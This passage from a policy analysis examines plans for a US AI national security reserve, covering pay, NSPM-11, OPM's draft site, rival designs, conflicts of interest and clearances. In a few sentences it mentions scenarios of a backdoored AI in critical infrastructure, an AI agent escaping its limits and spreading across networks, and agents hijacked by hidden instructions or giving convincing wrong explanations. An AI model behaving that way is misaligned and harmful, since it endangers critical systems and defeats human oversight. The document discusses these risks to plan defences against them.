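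Most temporary appointments do not fill this gap. People on IPA loans cannot supervise federal employees. Experts and consultants cannot either, and they cannot make final policy decisions. Schedule A is more flexible, but a new hire is unlikely to know the agency's legal duties or which other systems depend on the one that is failing.

If one permanent expert can supervise five outsiders, ten can supervise fifty. Any more would produce advice that nobody in government had time to check.

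### Pay

Low federal pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring those permanent experts than to borrowing outsiders. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, compares federal pay limits with pay at AI companies.

| | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Expert or consultant, highest base rate (2025) | About $163,000 |
| General Schedule, highest salary (2025) | $195,200 |
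| General Schedule, highest total with awards and bonuses (2025) | $250,600 |
| Median software engineer at AI companies | Over $500,000 |
| National security investment posts, highest salary | $400,000 |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Law & AI and the last from a White House memorandum, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*. The memorandum allows up to 400 positions for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who help secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials.

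A researcher who left a $500,000 job for the top General Schedule salary would give up about $305,000 a year. Over 30 working days, she would give up about $35,000, or nothing if her employer kept paying her. Pay alone should therefore rarely stop a willing company researcher from serving for a few weeks, as long as the agency gives her the right status.

The government could pay permanent AI specialists more. The law that permits the $400,000 salaries covers "critical positions", and Salvador and colleagues suggest that OPM extend it to AI jobs. They also propose a civilian version of the Pentagon's program for highly qualified experts, which can pay above the normal range. OPM's direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs lasts through 2028, but Salvador and colleagues think attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them. FedManager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech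 Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance* reports that OPM has also told agencies to reserve positions and money for technology hires.

Raising the salaries of 25 specialists from $195,200 to $400,000 would cost about $5 million a year. That is half the American testing center's budget, so the center could not pay for it without more money from Congress. A salary of $400,000 would still be below the industry median, but it might be enough to attract people who also want access to unreleased models and national security work.

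## Plans for an AI reserve corps

A government can avoid most of the delay in bringing in outside AI experts if it appoints and clears them before an emergency. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told officials to start building a reserve that could make this possible. By early December the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had drafted a recruitment website but had not announced any members. Research groups have published fuller designs, which differ on who should run the reserve and how much its members should work between emergencies.

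### One sentence in a memorandum

A single sentence in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI and national security, orders work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. It gives the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" that would help the government with AI national security issues "as needed". The director must coordinate with the secretary of homeland security and consult seven other senior officials as well as intelligence agencies.

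The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, released the same day, describes the memorandum as establishing the reserve. The memorandum requires much less. OPM could comply by holding a few planning meetings, and the text leaves most of the reserve's design open.

- Size. There is no target for membership and no list of skills.
- Pay. Members might receive a federal salary, keep their usual one or serve for nothing.
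- Clearances. The memorandum does not say which agency would sponsor them or when. It does tell security agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff. That could make later background checks easier, but it does not give anyone a clearance.
- Call-up. It names no official who may activate members and no event that would justify doing so.
- Money. The whole memorandum is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the reserve depends on existing budgets or on Congress.

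It is also unclear who qualifies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the members as private-sector talent. But "non-governmental" could also include people from universities and nonprofits, who would often have weaker ties to the companies involved in an emergency.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether a malfunction or an attack caused it. The public text never uses the term again, though a classified annex that the memorandum orders might. The definition also leaves out the misuse of a working model, such as by someone planning a biological attack. A reserve built around this definition would need engineers who can repair AI systems but might have no biologists.

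Even a well-designed reserve would need someone to activate it. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, but no US federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An official who received a prompt report might still not know who should activate the experts.

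### A website published by mistake

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Around that time, Trump announced two other bodies whose names are easy to confuse with the reserve's. *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September he proposed an "AI Force", comparing it to the Space Force but giving few details. In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explains that this group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due around the start of February 2027 and could change plans for the reserve.

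On December 1, OPM briefly put a draft recruitment page online at scout.gov, the clearest sign of progress on the reserve itself. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) summarizes a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. An OPM spokesperson told the newspaper that staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected the president's order.

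According to this account, members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would explain to federal leaders where advanced models are reliable, where they fail and how this affects critical systems. Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. Those accepted would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that lets people keep an outside salary. They would not advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working with ethics officials on the conflict-of-interest rules.

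The draft shows that OPM had begun work, which suggests that it formally met the deadline. The draft also settles a few of the questions that the memorandum left open. But a reserve that advises only the Defense Department would have a much narrower scope than the order, which refers to federal efforts in general. The Institute for Law & AI's study of surge capacity includes scenarios such as a hidden trigger in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, and an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks. Civilian agencies would have to handle much of the damage from either.

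The members may also be unpaid. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun that the government had tried unpaid roles before and found them difficult. A company researcher who served for a week would lose little if her employer kept paying her, but an independent researcher would lose income. The reserve could then consist mostly of company employees, who have the worst conflicts of interest.

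### Three fuller designs

The institute's study proposes a National AI Reserve Corps made up of independent researchers and people from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* recommends that Congress write a Cleared AI Talent Reserve into law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposed a third plan, the Tech Force Reserve, in its March 2026 brief on AI readiness.

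| | Federal reserve (order and draft site) | National AI Reserve Corps | Cleared AI Talent Reserve | Tech Force Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Emergency advice | AI emergencies | AI emergencies | Part-time technical work |
| Legal basis | Presidential memorandum | New law preferred | New law | Existing powers, then a pilot funded by Congress |
| Home | OPM is setting it up | Four candidates | Defense and intelligence | Defense Department |
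| Clearances | Required, sponsor unclear | Started on joining | Processed in advance | Covered by the budget |
| Pay | Unclear, possibly none | Federal rates or higher | Not specified | Paid, rate not specified |
| Joint drills | Not specified | Perhaps twice a year | Not specified | Not specified |
| Job protection | Not specified | Similar to military reservists | Not specified | Not specified |
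| Money | None provided | Dedicated funds | Funds from Congress, no amount given | $100 million |

The institute's plan is by far the most complete. A program office, perhaps led by a National AI Incident Coordinator, would recruit members by skill, manage their clearances and ethics reviews, and handle agencies' requests for help. It could hold drills alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway. To attract members, the institute suggests offering their employers recognition or tax incentives and giving members an easier route into later federal jobs.

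The institute compares four possible homes for the corps. The White House has prestige but lacks the staff to run operations, and a new president can easily abandon its programs. The Energy Department has many scientists and experience working with universities, but emergencies are not its main business. NIST, the measurement agency that houses the government's AI testing center, understands the technology but is probably too small for the job. The Department of Homeland Security has the best legal powers for emergencies and already runs a surge force, but several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute they would be less likely to join a program it sponsored.

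OPM, which is not one of the four, is good at advertising jobs and testing applicants but does not run emergency operations. In the US Tech Force, it leaves hiring and funding to other agencies, which LawAI expected to cause friction. The memorandum also makes homeland security OPM's main partner, which could put off some of the researchers the reserve most needs. If OPM does the recruiting, it would still be sensible to have an agency that handles emergencies command the members.

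Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that Congress has to act because a reserve created by the president lacks the money and legal authority to survive a change of administration. How quickly the president converted the US Digital Service supports this view, though FEMA's losses show that a statute gives only partial protection.

Job protection is a stronger argument for a law. Congress had to pass legislation to give disaster medical team members and FEMA's reservists a legal right to return to their regular jobs. A presidential memorandum can't require private employers to take reservists back. Without that right, an AI researcher whose manager refused to let her go would have to choose between the reserve and her career. Only Congress can also give the reserve real freedom to set pay.

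The institute also prefers a law, but it says OPM could act sooner by creating a special category of Schedule A appointments. This seems a reasonable way to start, because OPM could appoint and clear a first group of 50 people while Congress debates a law, and would learn how many of them have employers willing to release them.

The Tech Force Reserve differs most from the other plans in what its members do between emergencies. They could work for the Defense Department for up to 130 days a year, helping it adopt AI. They would then know the department's systems and people before an emergency, which disaster teams and cyber volunteers often did not. But a company might be willing to lend an engineer for a week in a crisis and not for 130 days, which is half a working year.

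The budget also suggests a part-time workforce more than a group on standby. Clearing 1,000 people would cost about $5 million. The other $95 million would pay for about 126,000 days of work, or 126 days from each member, at the top General Schedule salary of roughly $750 a working day. These figures leave out benefits and administration.

Keeping a group on standby costs much less. If 500 members attended six days of drills a year at the same daily rate, their pay would come to $2.25 million, and their clearances would add a one-time $2.5 million. Travel and a program office might double the total. That is cheap for a national emergency service, but it is nearly as much as the testing center's annual budget, so OPM could hardly find the money by cutting other AI spending.

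### Cheaper steps

The institute also recommends preparations that do not require a reserve. Agencies could list the AI security experts they already employ, with their clearances and any knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. They could do the same for contractors' staff and check whether each contract lets the agency redirect those people in an emergency. One contracting expert told the institute that contracts commonly allow this. These staff may already have clearances and accounts on government systems, so an agency could probably move some of them within days.

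New contracts could include a crisis clause. An agency could also sign standing agreements with several companies that would compete for each task, although competition would be weak in specialties that only two or three companies dominate. These measures would take months instead of years and would be worthwhile even if the reserve never opened. But they would not reach the many experts with no connection to a government contractor.

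The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, emphasizes permanent institutions more. CNAS (2025) treats incident response as one of three capacities the government needs, along with awareness of what AI can do and the ability to change policy quickly. It concludes that the president's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about implementation and legal authority, and recommends strengthening the testing center. A stronger center would help any of the reserves, because its staff could choose the members and check their work. But it would need to be several times larger to handle a large emergency without a reserve.

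### The 2027 defense bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a reserve through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The drafts the group reviewed in June 2026 contained four related sections, but none would create a reserve.

| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 833 | Require civilian purchasing staff at the Defense Department to maintain digital and AI literacy |
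| 834 | Require people in critical purchasing roles to demonstrate their skills |
| 1106 | Test the use of the US Tech Force in the department, with hiring based on skills |
| 1108 | Test faster recruitment in critical technologies, including AI |

Section 834 is relevant to emergencies because it would stop the department from treating a finished course or a certificate as sufficient proof of skill. FEMA made that mistake and ended up with formally qualified staff who could not do their jobs. Officials who understand AI would also be better at supervising outside experts. But Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the section's effect depends on how rigorously the department defines proficiency. The two recruitment tests are temporary and concern full-time staff.

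Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. If the final version leaves out a reserve, supporters will need a separate law or another year's bill.

### Two earlier reserves

The US government created a similar reserve in 1956, when President Eisenhower set up the National Defense Executive Reserve under a power Congress had added to the Defense Production Act in 1955. Business executives and other specialists would train in peacetime for senior government jobs, which they would take up if the country had to mobilize its economy for a major war. The government had borrowed executives in the Second World War and the Korean War, and the reserve was supposed to have them ready in advance.

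The full mobilization its planners had in mind never came. President Obama retained the reserve in a 2012 executive order, which made the secretary of homeland security responsible for coordinating it but let each agency decide whether to take part. By then it was largely dormant. The most likely reason is that its members had no regular work to do, so an agency short of money could let its unit lapse without any visible loss. NSPM-11 has the same weakness, because it doesn't require any agency to use the AI reserve or train with it.

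In its final report in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended a civilian reserve of technologists. Later that year Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to set up a National Digital Reserve Corps at the General Services Administration. Members would have signed up for three years and worked for the government 30 days a year.

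The bill did not become law, which is harder to explain because the idea had sponsors in both parties and the backing of a respected commission. Probably few members of Congress thought it urgent, as with the civilian cyber reserve that two senators proposed at about the same time. The government also had the US Digital Service and 18F for ordinary technology projects, so a new group of part-timers may have looked unnecessary. There is a stronger case that an AI reserve would fill a gap, since neither team specialized in dealing with failing AI models and one has closed.

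A fixed annual commitment is still a good idea. Thirty days is probably too many for researchers at leading AI companies, but five or six would keep members in touch with the agencies they would have to help. The commitment would not guarantee that members are free in an emergency.

### When a member's employer caused the emergency

The most obvious objection is that the people who know most about a failing model work for the company that made it. The draft website proposes keeping members away from matters involving their employers. That rule is sensible, but it could remove much of the reserve at once.

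A reserve of 200 might have 50 members from each of three large AI companies and 50 from universities and nonprofits. If one company's model fails, the rule excluding its staff leaves 150 people. But the other two companies compete with it and would gain if the government took the model offline. If ethics lawyers exclude those companies' staff too, 50 people remain. If half of them are available and 60 percent of those agree to serve, the government gets 15 people.

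OPM can reduce this problem by limiting how many members it recruits from any one employer and seeking more from outside the industry. It could also let competitors' employees do technical work that others can check, while officials make the decisions. The Institute for Law & AI suggests formal barriers that keep members from seeing information or joining discussions in which they have an interest. Lawyers would have to draft these barriers beforehand, because there would be no time in an emergency.

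The company's own engineers would still take part, but as its representatives. They would explain the model, and reserve members from elsewhere would test the explanation. A company might refuse to show a competitor's employee how its model works, so the government should also agree confidentiality terms with the main developers in advance. This objection is a good reason to choose members carefully, but not to do without a reserve.

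### Too few citizens and out-of-date skills

Another possible objection is that too few qualified people are eligible. Non-citizens earn most of the AI-related doctorates from American universities, and they can't get a security clearance. The number of people left depends heavily on whether applicants must already have a clearance or can get one after they are accepted, which is unclear from the summary of OPM's draft.

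The following invented figures illustrate how much this matters. They are based on the assumptions that the United States has 2,000 suitable specialists, half of them citizens, and that a quarter of those eligible would join.

| | Government clears new members | Applicants need a clearance already |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable specialists | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| US citizens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Can get a clearance, or already have one | 700 | 100 |
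| Join the reserve | 175 | 25 |
| Free and willing in a given week | about 53 | about 8 |

If OPM accepts only people who already have clearances, it will get many experienced defense contractors and few researchers from the leading AI companies. Paying a little over $5,000 to clear each new member would be a much better use of money than advertising more to the small pool of people who already have them.

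The public does seem interested in serving. The US Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. By June 2026, 911 people had passed OPM's tests and were available, or one for every 38 who had shown interest. Many of the rest presumably never applied, so this is not a pass rate. Still, the reserve would need rarer skills than the Tech Force, so it should expect to reject most of the people who come forward.

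The reserve could therefore realistically have one or two hundred members, not thousands. It could be larger if the government also enrolled non-citizens for unclassified work, which may include reproducing a fault in a public model.

Outdated skills are a smaller problem for a reserve than for permanent staff, because members keep learning in their ordinary jobs. The institute adds that the program office could change the mix of members as the technology changes. But the office would have to check that members' skills are still current, because a researcher who tested models for dangerous abilities in 2026 may be managing a sales team by 2028. A short practical test each year would catch this. Two-year appointments would also make it easier to replace members who have moved on to other work.

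Members' knowledge of government is more likely to fade. A busy engineer will not remember from one training day three years ago who may order a shutdown or how to handle classified files. This is why the joint drills matter most, and OPM's plans should include them from the start.

### An excuse for cutting permanent staff

The administration is planning the reserve after deep cuts to its own technology staff. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists said the government needs more than the "band aid" of outside advisers, Dagens reports. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned in Axios' *AI+ Government* that a "talent exodus" could open a gap between what the administration's wider AI policy promises and what agencies carry out.

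This criticism is largely right about the current situation. Outside experts depend on officials who can notice a problem, describe it and judge the experts' advice. Borrowed staff were also a poor substitute at FEMA because the agencies lending them were shrinking too.

The reserve did not cause the cuts, and cancelling it would not reverse them. The institute supports more permanent hiring but considers it unlikely while the government is reducing its workforce. Even a fully staffed government would want extra specialists in a large emergency. The reserve becomes harmful only if officials treat its members as substitutes for permanent employees, which is tempting because reservists cost almost nothing in a quiet year.

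Congress could guard against this by tying the size of the reserve to the number of permanent experts. If one official can supervise five outsiders, a reserve that might send 100 people needs 20 officials who understand AI and are free to direct them. That is about the whole staff of the testing center, so the government should hire more permanent experts before creating a larger reserve.

### Whether AI agents could do the work

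AI agents may soon make many of these experts unnecessary. These programs can run code, manage files and take other actions with little supervision. They could repeat thousands of tests overnight, compare two versions of a model and search months of records for the first sign of a fault. They need no background check or employer's permission. If the government had the computing power and contracts ready, it could start a hundred agents within minutes.

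This is a strong argument against a reserve of many hundreds, because much of their work would be laborious testing that agents do well. It is much weaker against a small reserve of senior specialists. Attackers can hijack agents with hidden instructions, as the America First Policy Institute points out, and anyone investigating an attack has to read large amounts of material that might contain such instructions. The agents might also run on the model that failed, or on a related one with the same flaw, and so overlook the cause.

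Investigators could reduce this risk by using agents from two or more uninvolved companies and comparing their conclusions. NSPM-11 helps by directing national security agencies to get the most advanced models from several suppliers quickly. But when the agents disagree, someone has to work out which is right. An official also has to take responsibility for deciding whether to shut down a hospital's software, and may reasonably want to question a person who understands the evidence.

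Five experts directing AI agents might do what thirty would do without them. The experts would need practice directing agents, including exercises in which an agent gives a convincing but wrong explanation. The government would also have to decide before an emergency which systems the agents may enter and who can stop them.
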